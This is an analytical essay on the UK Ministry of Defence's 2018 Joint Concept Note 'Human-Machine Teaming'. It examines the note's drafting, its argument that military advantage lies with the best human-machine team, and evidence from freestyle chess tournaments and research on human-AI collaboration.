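# UK Joint Concept Note 1/18, Human-Machine Teaming: its argument, its evidence and what became of it

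## What the note is and how it was produced

Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* ("the note"), is a British military paper about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. It is by the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre and runs to some sixty pages. The Ministry of Defence published it online in May 2018. Its main idea is that armed forces will gain their future advantage by combining people, AI and robots into fighting systems that outperform an opponent's (paragraph 4.1). "Joint" means that the note covers the navy, army and air force, and "1/18" means that it was the first such note of 2018.

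### DCDC and the standing of a concept note

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), wrote the note. From Shrivenham, near Swindon, DCDC produced forecasts of strategic trends, concepts for future forces and doctrine for existing ones. In a pamphlet, DCDC (2016) described itself as "The MOD's independent think tank". It was free to think beyond current plans, but it sat inside the ministry and issued the note at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures*, the web page of the body that DCDC became in July 2024, describes the concepts team as looking beyond current policy and budgets at how Defence might operate over the next 20 years.

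That licence separates a concept from doctrine and from policy, and the difference affects how much authority a statement in the note has. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), which DCDC issued in Britain with national additions, defines doctrine as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions". Doctrine is authoritative, although commanders must apply it with judgement, and it must be based on existing forces and equipment. Policy prescribes what forces are to do and not to do (paragraph 1.7). An operational concept is only a proposed solution to a problem, which NATO tests in experiments before considering whether to write doctrine in support of it (paragraph 1.12).

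In 2018 a British headquarters meant large numbers of staff in static locations with big installed computer systems, as DCDC complains in paragraph 2.8, and doctrine existed to help those staff plan and run operations. In paragraph 2.13 DCDC imagines a largely virtual headquarters that commanders could reach from their own vehicles. That paragraph did not require any commander to build one. Somebody would have to decide on it, pay for it and try it out before doctrine could describe it.

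Concepts can shape what an army buys and teaches. The foreword to a land concept from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC, 2012) presents it as the foundation for the Army's operational and tactical doctrine and the basis for its personnel, structures and equipment. The 2018 note has a more modest stated purpose, which is to guide the development of future forces and "help frame" strategy and policy on automation and autonomy (preface, paragraph 1). The Chiefs of Staff authorised its release, and it is good evidence of what the ministry's concept writers thought in 2018, but it is weak evidence of what the ministry had decided to do.

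### The papers around it

According to its preface (paragraph 3), the note is subordinate to Joint Concept Note 1/17, *Future Force Concept* (2017), and expands on that paper's findings. It is also meant to be consistent with Joint Concept Note 2/17, *Future of Command and Control* (2017). The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre wrote all three papers, and the Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the two from 2017.

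A timeline in the parent paper orders plans and concepts by the period they cover. Plans for operating the current force come first, followed by plans for the force already funded, about ten years out. The *Future Force Concept* covers the period from ten to twenty years ahead. *Future Operating Environment 2035* and *Global Strategic Trends – Out to 2045* come after it and describe the world in which any such force would have to work. According to DCDC's summary in the command paper, they predict constant competition between states and ever faster technological change, above all in digital technology (paragraph 1.1).

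The parent paper argues that the forces must exploit information better, integrate more closely and adapt faster. From this, DCDC drew nine questions that Defence "should not ignore", including how to generate mass, secure skilled people and bring new equipment into service quickly. The command paper explicitly takes up one of the nine, agile command and control, and its foreword already mentions exploiting the "cognitive advantages of both human and machine". The 2018 note has no assigned question, but its closing deductions include passages on mass and skills, so it can reasonably be read as a partial answer to several of the nine.

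One of these supporting documents, *Global Strategic Trends – Out to 2045*, dated from June 2014, before most of the advances in AI that the note describes. *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow?* (2018), on the government blog Foresight Projects, reported that DCDC replaced it with a new edition on 15 October 2018. This was five months too late for the note to use.

### What is on record about the drafting

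The note names no author, and neither does its official web page. The foreword carries only the job titles of the Ministry of Defence's Chief Scientific Adviser and the Director of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC). The Chief Scientific Adviser was then Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a roboticist known for his work on how robots map and navigate unfamiliar surroundings. The director that year was Major General Mitch Mitchell, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Research partnership visits Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC)* (2018). The foreword shows that both men's offices supported the paper, but not that either man wrote any of it. Six years later, DCDC did name the writers of *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), one of five information notes it released unedited ahead of a new concept note on command and control.

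The preface lists the inputs as operational lessons and experiments from NATO, international partners, Joint Forces Command and the three services; work by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, and by a ministry team called the Innovation and Research InSight Unit; and a "broad academic and industry network". Apart from Dstl and the InSight Unit, the list repeats, almost item for item, the one DCDC had printed in the parent paper ten months earlier. The repeated items look like standard wording and are little guide to who contributed to this paper in particular, though the consultation may have been wide.

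DCDC did have such a network. Oxford's CCW programme, which studies the changing character of war, ran events for DCDC, sent it interns and helped with preparations for other papers. In 2018 the research institute RAND Europe was leading a consortium to supply DCDC with research and analysis. Nothing in the note itself links it to either organisation.

An outside reader cannot check the note's British evidence from its references. DCDC describes trials that Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ ran in 2016 on how many uncrewed systems an operator can handle, but gives no reference for them. It says a Royal Navy exercise, Information Warrior 17, produced impressive results in spotting abnormal behaviour (footnote 40), but cites no report. It also warns that only UK military personnel can open the InSight Unit's survey of British research on autonomy (footnote 8). The public sources are largely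 American: Greg Allen and Taniel Chan on AI and national security, John Hawley on accidents with the Patriot missile, T.X. Hammes on cheap weapons, and some magazine articles and company blogs. Footnote 39 links to a news item from February 2018, so DCDC was still adding material within three months of publication.

The *Writers' Handbook* (2023) of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) has writers start from a project initiation document with an agreed outline, then move through working drafts and study drafts with help from a publishing team. That edition came out five years after the note, so it can only indicate DCDC's general practice. The published note does not mention any workshops or show whether DCDC changed its mind between drafts.

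### The moment: May 2018

The UK Ministry of Defence published the note on 18 May 2018, according to the note's official page, *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018). Three days later the ministry replaced the file with one containing a "small editorial change", which it did not specify.

Military readers already knew the theme from American defence planning, where an "offset" is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in numbers. Nuclear weapons provided the first offset in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft provided the second from the 1970s. The Pentagon launched a third offset strategy in 2014, with AI and autonomy at its centre. In footnote 35, DCDC calls this strategy the best known of its kind among UK military audiences and says it draws heavily on "man-machine teaming". DCDC adds that Russia and China had announced similar programmes before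 the Americans did.

On 21 May, the day of the editorial change, Defence Secretary Gavin Williamson announced an AI Lab at Dstl's site in Porton Down, during the first joint meeting of the British and American defence innovation boards. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Flagship AI Lab announced as Defence Secretary hosts first meet*, the lab would work on autonomous vehicles, decision aids for commanders, computer network defence and ways to counter fake news. Dstl was then delivering more than £20 million of AI-related research. The announcement does not mention the note, though their subjects overlap heavily.

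In paragraph 1.12, DCDC reported that technology companies were buying start-ups to get their staff, at an average of $5–10 million for each expert. At that price and the exchange rate of the time, the £20 million would have secured about three to five people. DCDC also wrote that commercial investment in AI and robotics "dwarfs that of any state" (paragraph 1.7) and that Defence would struggle to compete for recruits (paragraph 1.13).

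Campaigners agreed that the civil sector was ahead but drew a different lesson from it. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a study for the pressure group Drone Wars UK, surveyed British research that could contribute to armed drones able to choose their own targets, and called for a treaty to ban such weapons. States were discussing a ban at the United Nations when the note came out. The note repeats the ministry's position that it had no lethal autonomous systems and no plans to develop any (preface, paragraph 6). Burt reports the complaint that this assurance depended on an unusual British definition of the term.

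### Readers, contents and basic terms

DCDC wrote for officials who make policy and strategy, scientists, the staff who design and buy future forces, and operational commanders (preface, paragraph 7). The foreword also calls for a "clear public debate" on how far people are prepared to trust machines. The note covers the period to 2035, and its conclusions are conditional on AI remaining narrow.

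The note has four chapters, each ending in a box of deductions. Chapter 1 covers the economics of AI, including what it needs, why private companies lead and why skilled people are scarce. Chapter 2 describes how machines might first support existing equipment, then work alongside it and finally replace some of it, with separate passages on headquarters, cyber operations, uncrewed platforms and ways of defeating them. Chapter 3 follows the effects of machines on a fight, from observation to action. Chapter 4, which DCDC calls "the heart of the concept", covers what people and machines each do well, how to design a force around both, and when to trust the result. The note ends with a summary of the main deductions, a short annex on the meaning of autonomy and a glossary. Paragraphs are numbered by chapter, so 3.13 is the thirteenth paragraph of chapter 3.

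*Remote and automated systems* (RAS) is one of three terms that recur throughout the note. It is the collective name for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, surface vessels and submarines. One example is a small quadcopter that a soldier sends over a wall to look at the other side. DCDC applies the term to everything from a disposable drone weighing under 200 grams to an aircraft carrier refitted with AI and robotics, and also to software alone, such as AI used in command or cyber operations (preface, paragraph 4). Because the term is so broad, a claim about RAS may apply very differently to a cheap drone and a planning program.

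*Narrow AI* is AI optimised for specific tasks. The note's example is facial recognition software (paragraph 2.3), which can match a face against a database but cannot plan a supply route. Engineers can modify a narrow tool for other work, whereas artificial general intelligence would take on any kind of problem without modification (footnote 3).

The *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of fighting that comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Suppose an air-defence crew observes a dot on the radar. They orient themselves by using its height, its speed and the day's flight plans to work out that it is probably an airliner. They decide to hold fire, and they act by continuing to track it. What the aircraft does next gives them something new to observe, and the cycle starts again. The diagram in chapter 3 puts previous experience, cultural traditions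 and new information inside the orientation step, so two crews looking at the same dot may understand it differently. It also has an arrow marked "implicit guidance and control" that bypasses the decision step, since a practised crew can often go straight from understanding to action.

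## The central argument: advantage lies with the best team

DCDC never sets out its argument in one place. The conclusion comes in the middle of chapter 3, and most of the reasons for it come later, in chapter 4. In logical order, with the paragraphs that support each step, it runs like this:

1. AI and robotics will transform war, and many actors will get hold of them (1.1, 1.10).
2. Machines excel at tasks that someone can reduce to rules. People excel at context, ambiguity and new situations (4.3 to 4.7).
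3. Automated systems fail abruptly outside the limits of their design (3.9, 4.2).
4. A well-designed combination of people and machines therefore outperforms either alone.
5. So advantage lies "more likely with the most effective human-machine team" (3.13).

Premise 4 has no paragraph number because DCDC does not state it in those words. Paragraph 4.1 is about teams outperforming their opponents, rather than outperforming a machine on its own. The plainest statement that a team can beat a machine on its own is Garry Kasparov's remark about a chess tournament, which DCDC quotes. But the argument depends on the premise, and chapter 4 makes little sense without it.

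The argument's first premise is that AI and robotics will spread widely. If everyone can buy them, possession might not be enough, and a lasting lead has to come from how they are used. DCDC ranks these technologies with radio, aircraft, computers and nuclear weapons (1.1), and expects the civilian market to spread them (1.10). Makers of phones, quadcopters and self-driving cars need navigation, remote operation and image recognition, so civilian demand drives the price down and "minor actors" can afford what only rich states once had. By 2018 all sides in Syria, Iraq and Ukraine were already flying drones (2.27).

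Joint Concept Note 1/18 concludes cautiously that advantage will not "automatically" lie with the newest or most expensive algorithm, and will "more likely" lie with the best team. Its summaries make firmer claims than its reasoning supports. The summary box at the end of chapter 3 drops the "more likely". In 4.4, DCDC warns that a certain kind of design will be "less resilient or effective", but the closing deductions (paragraph 8) call the same design "neither resilient nor effective".

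### What people and machines each do well

DCDC suggests judging how hard a task is to automate by how easily someone could codify it, meaning write down its rules, its measures of success and the features to recognise. It rejects as poor the common assumption that a task must be hard to automate if it takes a lot of thought (4.3). Accounting, insurance estimates, legal document review and medical diagnosis pay well but turn out to be automatable, and much more easily than low-paid work such as waiting at tables and caring for elderly people.

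Paragraphs 4.5 and 4.6 apply the idea to different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Machines do it well | Machines do it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Handling data | Searching and sorting documents, business records, genetic data | Making sense of images, sound and surroundings |
| Analysis | Counting, classifying, playing games | Reading a road scene, predicting what people will do |
| Physical action | Manufacturing, flying, driving | Delicate work by touch, handling soft objects |
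| New situations | Problems that resemble the training data | Problems unlike anything in the training data |

DCDC adds that machines were already outperforming people at some tasks in the right-hand column, including image recognition, and that they do not get tired. People do better in new situations because they can use skills they already have. Their improvised answer may be imperfect, but it is likely to be more useful than a machine's failure.

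The table follows a well-known list from 1951, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors made eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, to guide the design of air traffic control. They gave people judgement, improvisation, pattern perception and inductive reasoning, and gave machines speed, force, repetition and deduction. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a good approximation but accept that machines have since taken over some of the human entries, such as recognising faces. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. DCDC makes a similar allowance by limiting its conclusions to narrow AI. Premise 2 describes the machines of a particular period, so it could become false as machines change, even if people stay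 the same.

DCDC's best illustration is a soldier on foot assaulting a building in a city (4.7). A figure appears with a weapon, and the soldier must decide whether it is "a child who has picked up a gun, or a combatant". Image recognition may well find the person and the gun, since engineers can collect thousands of labelled pictures of both, but neither label settles which it is. The soldier might also notice how the figure is holding the gun, whether a fighter has just dropped it there, or whether an adult is shouting at the child to put it down. The answer changes if the figure puts the gun down. It would be very hard to list all these cues in advance, and harder still to say how much each should count.

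The same soldier has to open doors, climb ropes and ladders, use tools and shift rubble. DCDC describes these actions as almost instinctive for a person and "exceptionally difficult or impossible for the robot". It accepts that robots will help in urban fighting more generally. A small drone could look through the upper windows first, for example, leaving the soldier to decide who is a threat and to go in. The example depends on human judgement and dexterity, and machines may catch up with one sooner than the other.

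### The alternatives that DCDC rejects

DCDC first argues that buying the newest algorithm is not enough for a force to win. It still writes in paragraph 1.8 that actors with the best AI will have "a significant advantage", which in the extreme case could be permanent, and in 3.17 that small networks of good AI could defeat massed forces with inferior AI.

The note also argues against designing systems by automating whatever can be automated and leaving people the rest (4.4). Suppose a headquarters automates its tracking of enemy vehicles and keeps two people to watch the screen. People struggle to stay attentive when watching a screen, and their skills fade without practice (3.10). When the software encounters something unfamiliar, the two people meant to step in may no longer understand what it was doing, so the headquarters has become more fragile even though it needs fewer staff.

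DCDC's own rule about codifying tasks seems to lead to this design, because giving machines whatever someone can codify leaves people with the rest. de Winter and Dodou quote the psychologist James Reason on this paradox: a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and only the rest needs human flexibility. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that failure to build a machine for some function merely shows our ignorance of how people perform it, which would make the human share of the work only what engineers have not yet learned to automate.

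In paragraphs 4.9 to 4.11, DCDC proposes that operators be able to raise or lower the level of automation during a task as the risk changes, so that neither the human nor the machine has a fixed share of the work. A drone might fly itself along an empty road and return to direct control near a school. The designer starts with human attention, which is scarce, and uses automation to free it for the decisions that matter most. This differs from the design in 4.4, but the difference can be hard to see in practice. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from the British institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, agrees with DCDC that humans and machines have complementary strengths. Yet it advises militaries to delegate tasks to machines "as much as possible" and to move people to the edge of what machines can do, which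 sounds very like the design in 4.4.

DCDC mostly implies its rejection of full autonomy. It gives the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous systems in the preface (paragraph 6), denies in Annex A that any machine in the era of narrow AI has ethical or legal autonomy, and writes in 4.9 that the assessment of risk "will remain a human responsibility". These statements concern policy, definitions and responsibility, and DCDC never argues that a force consisting only of machines would lose.

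Paragraph 3.13 comes closest to a military argument. DCDC writes that machines' actions "will still demand human oversight", even when they are trading rapid decisions with a similarly equipped enemy, because machines may interact in ways that depart from their managers' goals and events may go beyond what they can handle. Elsewhere it allows for greater autonomy, for instance in uncrewed combat aircraft that outpace human reactions (2.3) and in automated weapons that might obey the law of war better than people do (4.22). Kaushal and colleagues write more directly that teaming is "not synonymous with full autonomy", because full autonomy lacks the interdependence of human and machine, although they also think teams could be a step towards it.

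### From the quality of a platform to the quality of a force

Armed forces often judge quality one machine at a time, by a tank's armour or a fighter's radar. A cheap drone does badly in most such comparisons, so DCDC proposes to change qualitative superiority "from an attribute of the platform to an attribute of the force" (4.14).

If a company of soldiers has ten cheap drones, each of which only one operator can control, a drone is useful only when its operator is in the right place. If the drones are shared instead, whoever has the best view can take one over and release it afterwards (4.12, 4.13), which makes the company more effective without improving the drones themselves. Sharing also needs limits. In DCDC's example, a watchkeeper in an operations room may, with permission, briefly turn an aircraft's camera to show the pilot a target, but may not try to fly the aircraft.

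A force can buy and install an algorithm, but training, interfaces and rules about who may control what belong to the force as a whole, and an opponent cannot get them by buying the same software. This links chapter 4 to the conclusion about advantage. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study of attitudes in the Australian Army, gives a historical parallel. French tanks in 1940 were in many respects technically better than German ones, but French officers dismissed armoured manoeuvre and relied on defence because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations.

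DCDC still needs a way to recognise a good team before the battle. If "most effective" only means "the one that wins", the conclusion is true by definition and no use to a planner. DCDC suggests measuring how well a force applies human mental and physical ability, which it expects to "correlate strongly" with adaptability, but it offers no data for that correlation. An exercise could produce some, for example by changing the mission halfway through and timing how long each force takes to reassign its drones.

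### The missing premise: what coordination costs

Premises 2 and 3, that people and machines have different strengths and that machines have a dangerous weakness, do not establish that a combination of the two outperforms either alone. Working together takes time and attention, and partners can rely on each other at the wrong moments. The argument needs a further premise, that the gains from combining people and machines outweigh these drawbacks.

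*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives a numerical example of the gap. The example has two equally common situations, A and B, and scores each partner by "loss", where lower is better. The person decides how far to rely on the algorithm. In each situation the pair's loss is a weighted average, (1 − *w*)*a* + *wh*, where *a* is the algorithm's loss, *h* is the person's and *w* is the weight on the person's own view. In all three cases below, the person alone averages 0.75 and the algorithm alone averages 0.50.

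| Case | Person's loss (A, B) | Algorithm's loss (A, B) | Weight on the person (A, B) | Pair's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Better reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Better reliance, sharper differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first case premise 2 is true, because the algorithm is better in A and the person is better in B. The pair still does worse than either alone, because the person trusts their own view in A and the algorithm in B. When the person chooses better which of the two to rely on, the pair comes down to 0.53, which beats the person but not the algorithm. The pair beats both only in the third case, where the partners' strengths differ more sharply. The result therefore depends on how large the differences are and on whether the team knows who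 is better at a given moment.

The example leaves out the time and attention that teamwork takes. Let *k* be that loss, in the same units as the other losses. The pair then beats the algorithm only if the average of *w*(*a* − *h*) across all situations is greater than *k*. DCDC's argument relies on this premise without stating it.

Some of the note's own observations suggest that *k* can be large. In 3.9 it describes an automated system that reaches its limit and hands the problem to someone who has not been following it and has no time to catch up. A person is wanted there because machines fail abruptly, but an abrupt failure may leave that person unable to help. The Fitts report had urged "great caution" about this in 1951. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) describes a related "monitoring paradox", in which organisations automate a job because the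 machine does it better and then ask people to check the machine.

DCDC's best reply is that premise 4 is about a *well-designed* combination, so a failed pairing does not refute the claim that a good one exists. DCDC can also reply that much of chapters 3 and 4 is about reducing these problems. It asks for intuitive controls and for tasks that involve searching and exploring, which keep operators engaged (3.11). It also asks for warnings early enough to act on (4.11) and for people and machines to train together (4.15).

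Theory gives this reply some support. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for turning several partners' probability estimates into a yes-or-no answer. Unless a rule almost always follows the same partner, it will sometimes do worse than the least accurate partner. But they found one arrangement with guarantees, in which one partner catches the other's obvious errors. The oversight in 3.13 closely resembles this arrangement, provided the overseer is alert enough to notice those errors.

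Teams also benefit when their members make different kinds of error. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because their mistakes tended to cancel out. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove that once the partners' errors are too closely correlated, no method of combining their answers by confidence will beat the better partner. Their proof does not cover discussion that produces a new answer, so it has little bearing on a planning officer who argues with the software and ends up with a third plan.

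Combining humans and machines does not automatically produce a better team. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting tests, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors needed to complement humans, and that changing the prompts did little to help. According to MIT Sloan's account, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. Premise 4 is best read as a conditional claim that a force would have to establish for each kind of task.

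### Stronger machines and unequal opponents

Even a good team may not keep outperforming its own machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. Its main example of bad use is double counting. Suppose an intelligence officer sees vehicle tracks in a drone video, and an AI system reports an enemy column from the same video. If the officer treats these as two independent sources, the AI's report can make the officer's judgement worse.

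The effect of improving the AI depends on how much its information overlaps with the officer's. With little overlap, the team does best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI worsens the officer's performance, a stronger one makes the team best, and a still stronger one does better alone. With heavy overlap, the team is never best. If people do not get better at using AI, the AI alone eventually does best in all three cases.

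DCDC can answer that it wants people to improve, which is the purpose of the joint training in 4.15. The model also leaves out the enemy. A real opponent looks for situations that are new to the machine, which is where DCDC expects people to add most (4.6). This prolongs the human contribution but does not make it permanent.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also has a gap, because premise 4 compares a team with its own members, whereas the conclusion compares one force with another. A team could outperform its own person and its own machine and still lose to an enemy with a much better machine. Cheap technology narrows such differences, but in 1.10 DCDC expects the wealthiest actors to keep "exclusive access to the most capable systems". The best way to close the gap is to limit the conclusion to opponents who are "similarly equipped", as in 3.13. Between forces with comparable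 AI, it is reasonable to expect the quality of teamwork to matter more. Kaushal and colleagues similarly argue that the West cannot assume a technical lead over China, so the effect of its technology will depend on how well it fits AI into its methods of fighting. The note's conclusion has much less support when the opponent has far better AI.

### Simple battlespaces and machines in charge

In paragraph 3.12 DCDC further limits its conclusion by conceding that it expects machines to dominate "discrete, non-complex areas of battlespace only containing combatants". In open ocean with no civilian shipping, for example, the problem of the child with a gun does not arise. If machines do nearly all the work there, the side with the better machine should usually win, and premise 5 looks wrong for that part of the war.

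The best reply is that somebody still has to decide which areas are simple and notice when that changes, for example because a fishing boat sails in or the enemy starts to imitate one. DCDC writes that context will be critical in setting the bounds of automation, and that commanders will weigh the advantages against the risk. On this reading, the campaign may still go to the side with the best team, even if machines win the separate engagements.

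But the reply works only if "team" has a definite meaning. If every machine that a person switches on counts as part of a team, then every force has teams and the claim cannot be proved wrong. Kaushal and colleagues define a team more strictly, as involving a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the person and the machine. Under this definition, a commander who moves the boundary of an automated zone in response to the machines' reports would be teaming with them, but one who launches them and waits would not.

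Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, accept that people and machines will fight together but expect the machines to lead. The centaur, with a human head on an animal's body, is the usual image for a team under human direction. The minotaur has a bull's head on a human body and stands for a team directed by machines. Sparrow and Henschke point out that software in Amazon's warehouses selects the items for people to fetch. In war, software could choose the targets while soldiers haul and load the guns.

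Sparrow and Henschke accept half of DCDC's urban example, agreeing that clearing a building needs people because robots cope badly with rubble, mud and loose objects. They dispute the other half, arguing that AI is already better at the thinking that war requires than robots are at the physical work. The thinking can also be easier in some engagements, where every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target. They suggest that victory may eventually depend on "which force has the better AI", which is close to the view that DCDC rejects.

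However, their tanks and submarines belong to the simple battlespace of 3.12, unlike the figure with the gun. Sparrow and Henschke also concede that AI cannot yet direct a whole war, partly because simulations of terrain and people are too poor for it to learn from. DCDC's case for human leadership is therefore strongest in crowded places and weak in empty ones. Even in a crowded street, it depends on the soldier using their own judgement. Sparrow and Henschke cite research showing that people over-trust machines that have usually been right. A soldier who fires whenever the headset marks a threat adds nothing to the machine's decision, even if officially in charge.

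## Evidence that teams outperform people or machines alone

Someone has to score the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task to learn whether a soldier who sometimes overrules the headset does better than the headset would alone. If the team beats the person, that is a reason to buy the machine, but the reason to keep both is that the team beats each of them alone. DCDC's argument depends on this second claim, because a force whose machines did better without people would have no military reason to team them.

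In chapter 4, DCDC relies on two public examples, a 2005 chess tournament and the 2003 Patriot air defence accidents (4.1, 4.2). It also mentions ALPHA, an AI fighter pilot, as one of the results that led observers to expect human superiority to end.

### When a person's corrections help

Suppose a program labels radar contacts as hostile or friendly and gets 90% of them right. A person reviews every label and can reverse it. Let *r* be the share of the program's errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct labels that the person wrongly reverses. The team's accuracy is then:

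0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*r*

The first term is the correct labels that survive the review, and the second is the errors that the person repairs. The team beats the program only if 0.1*r* is greater than 0.9*w*. This means *r* must exceed 9*w*, because there are nine correct labels that the person could spoil for every error they could repair.

Out of 1,000 contacts, the program labels 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. A person who corrects half the errors adds 50 right answers. If that person also changes 3% of the correct labels to wrong ones, the team loses 27 and finishes with 92.3% right. At 8%, it loses 72 and finishes with 87.8%, below the program's own 90%, even though the person catches just as many errors. If the same person would get 80% right without help, the 87.8% team still outperforms the person alone, but not the program alone.

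As the machine becomes more accurate, the person can make far fewer mistaken overrides before the team does worse than the machine alone. At 99% accuracy, *r* must exceed 99*w* for the team to do better. The table assumes that the person corrects half of the machine's errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Largest share of correct answers the person can override before the team does worse than the machine | Team's accuracy if the person overrides 3% of them |
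|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 96.5% |

A reviewer who raises the 90% program's accuracy by 2.3 points would lower the 99% program's by about 2.5. In practice, people may learn to leave a good program alone, which lowers *w*. But the errors that remain in a better program may be the hardest to spot, which lowers *r*. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not in air defence.

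### The 2005 chess tournament

In June 2005 the chess server Playchess.com finished a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any human or electronic help. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as "ZackS". Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters in the event. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat a Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, and his strong human partner by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, with one win and three draws.

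They used three home computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and ran commercial chess programs, mainly Fritz and Shredder. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the two men describe how they chose a move. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and then compared the different programs' evaluations of the promising lines. They knew which kinds of position each program tended to evaluate wrongly.

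They had also prepared heavily. Stephen had tried out the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games on the server, and its sharpest move came from a correspondence game he had found some months before. Later in the decisive game, which they won, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair played a queen move because they thought it would force their opponent to misplace his own queen.

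Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, concluded from a victory by amateurs that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. DCDC quotes this in 4.1, then adds, after an ellipsis, a sentence that calls human strategic guidance combined with a computer's tactical acuity "overwhelming". In the note, that sentence reads as a comment on the amateurs' victory, but Kasparov wrote it earlier in his article, about strong players who needed only laptops to beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer.

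The change obscures the difference between two findings with different implications for planners. If the teams succeeded because of human strategic judgement, a force should put its best tacticians beside the machines. But if they succeeded because of their process, it should look for people who know how the software tends to behave and work through its suggestions methodically. Those people may not be the force's best tacticians.

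The PAL-CSS Freestyle chess tournament supports the claim that a team can beat a machine alone. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Both Hydra machines had already been eliminated, though the larger one had some human help. The only quarter-finalist that ran without human intervention, a powerful server called Dieb Fritz, lost heavily to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

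But nobody entered the amateurs' three computers on their own, so nobody knows how much the two men added. They also won the final by only one game, which is weak evidence, and admitted that they had probably been losing at one point in their quarter-final. Luck alone does not explain their win, since they had already come first in both the qualifier and the main event, and ChessBase later reported that Cramton had reached the final of another freestyle tournament.

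The date of the freestyle event matters more than the margin, because it took place when the best players and the best programs were still fairly close in strength. In August 2005 IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* described the scales as "finally tipping" from grandmasters to machines. Kasparov thought contests between people and computers had been interesting only between 1994 and 2004, because the machines "quickly went from too weak to too strong", and the freestyle event came just after that decade. Teams have a good chance when neither partner is far ahead of the other, but by May 2018 chess machines had been far ahead for years.

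### What happened to human help in chess

Two years after the amateurs' win, an engine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth freestyle tournament. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines without human help and that no grandmaster qualified. The ZackS account finished 54th. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, so engines alone and human-computer teams qualified at roughly the same rate. In 2005, only one of the eight quarter-finalists was an engine playing alone.

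Teams still did better over the whole series, which ran until 2008, but time to think mattered to them. When the organisers shortened the games for the second tournament, in 2006, four engines reached the final without human help. Nickel wrote that many players wanted longer games, mainly because people might then have more chance to contribute. This is awkward for DCDC, which expects teams to fight at a faster tempo.

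Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same chess players across three kinds of tournament: people playing unaided, people playing with engines, and engines playing by themselves after people had chosen and tuned them. Ordinary chess skill explained results when people played unaided, but it stopped helping in the tournaments with engines. The skills that mattered there were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. Players still differed consistently in how well they worked with engines or set them up.

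This is the best support that chess offers for the note's conclusion. Everybody could buy much the same engines, so differences between engines did not explain who won, and some people consistently got more out of them than others. But it is also a problem for premise 2, which holds that people contribute judgement of context that machines lack, because chess judgement lost its value in these tournaments. The study also compared teams only with one another, so it does not show that any team beats an engine playing alone.

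Correspondence chess gives humans the best remaining chance to improve on an engine's play, because players may use engines and can spend days on a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that winning margins were once wide. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. In the 32nd championship, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

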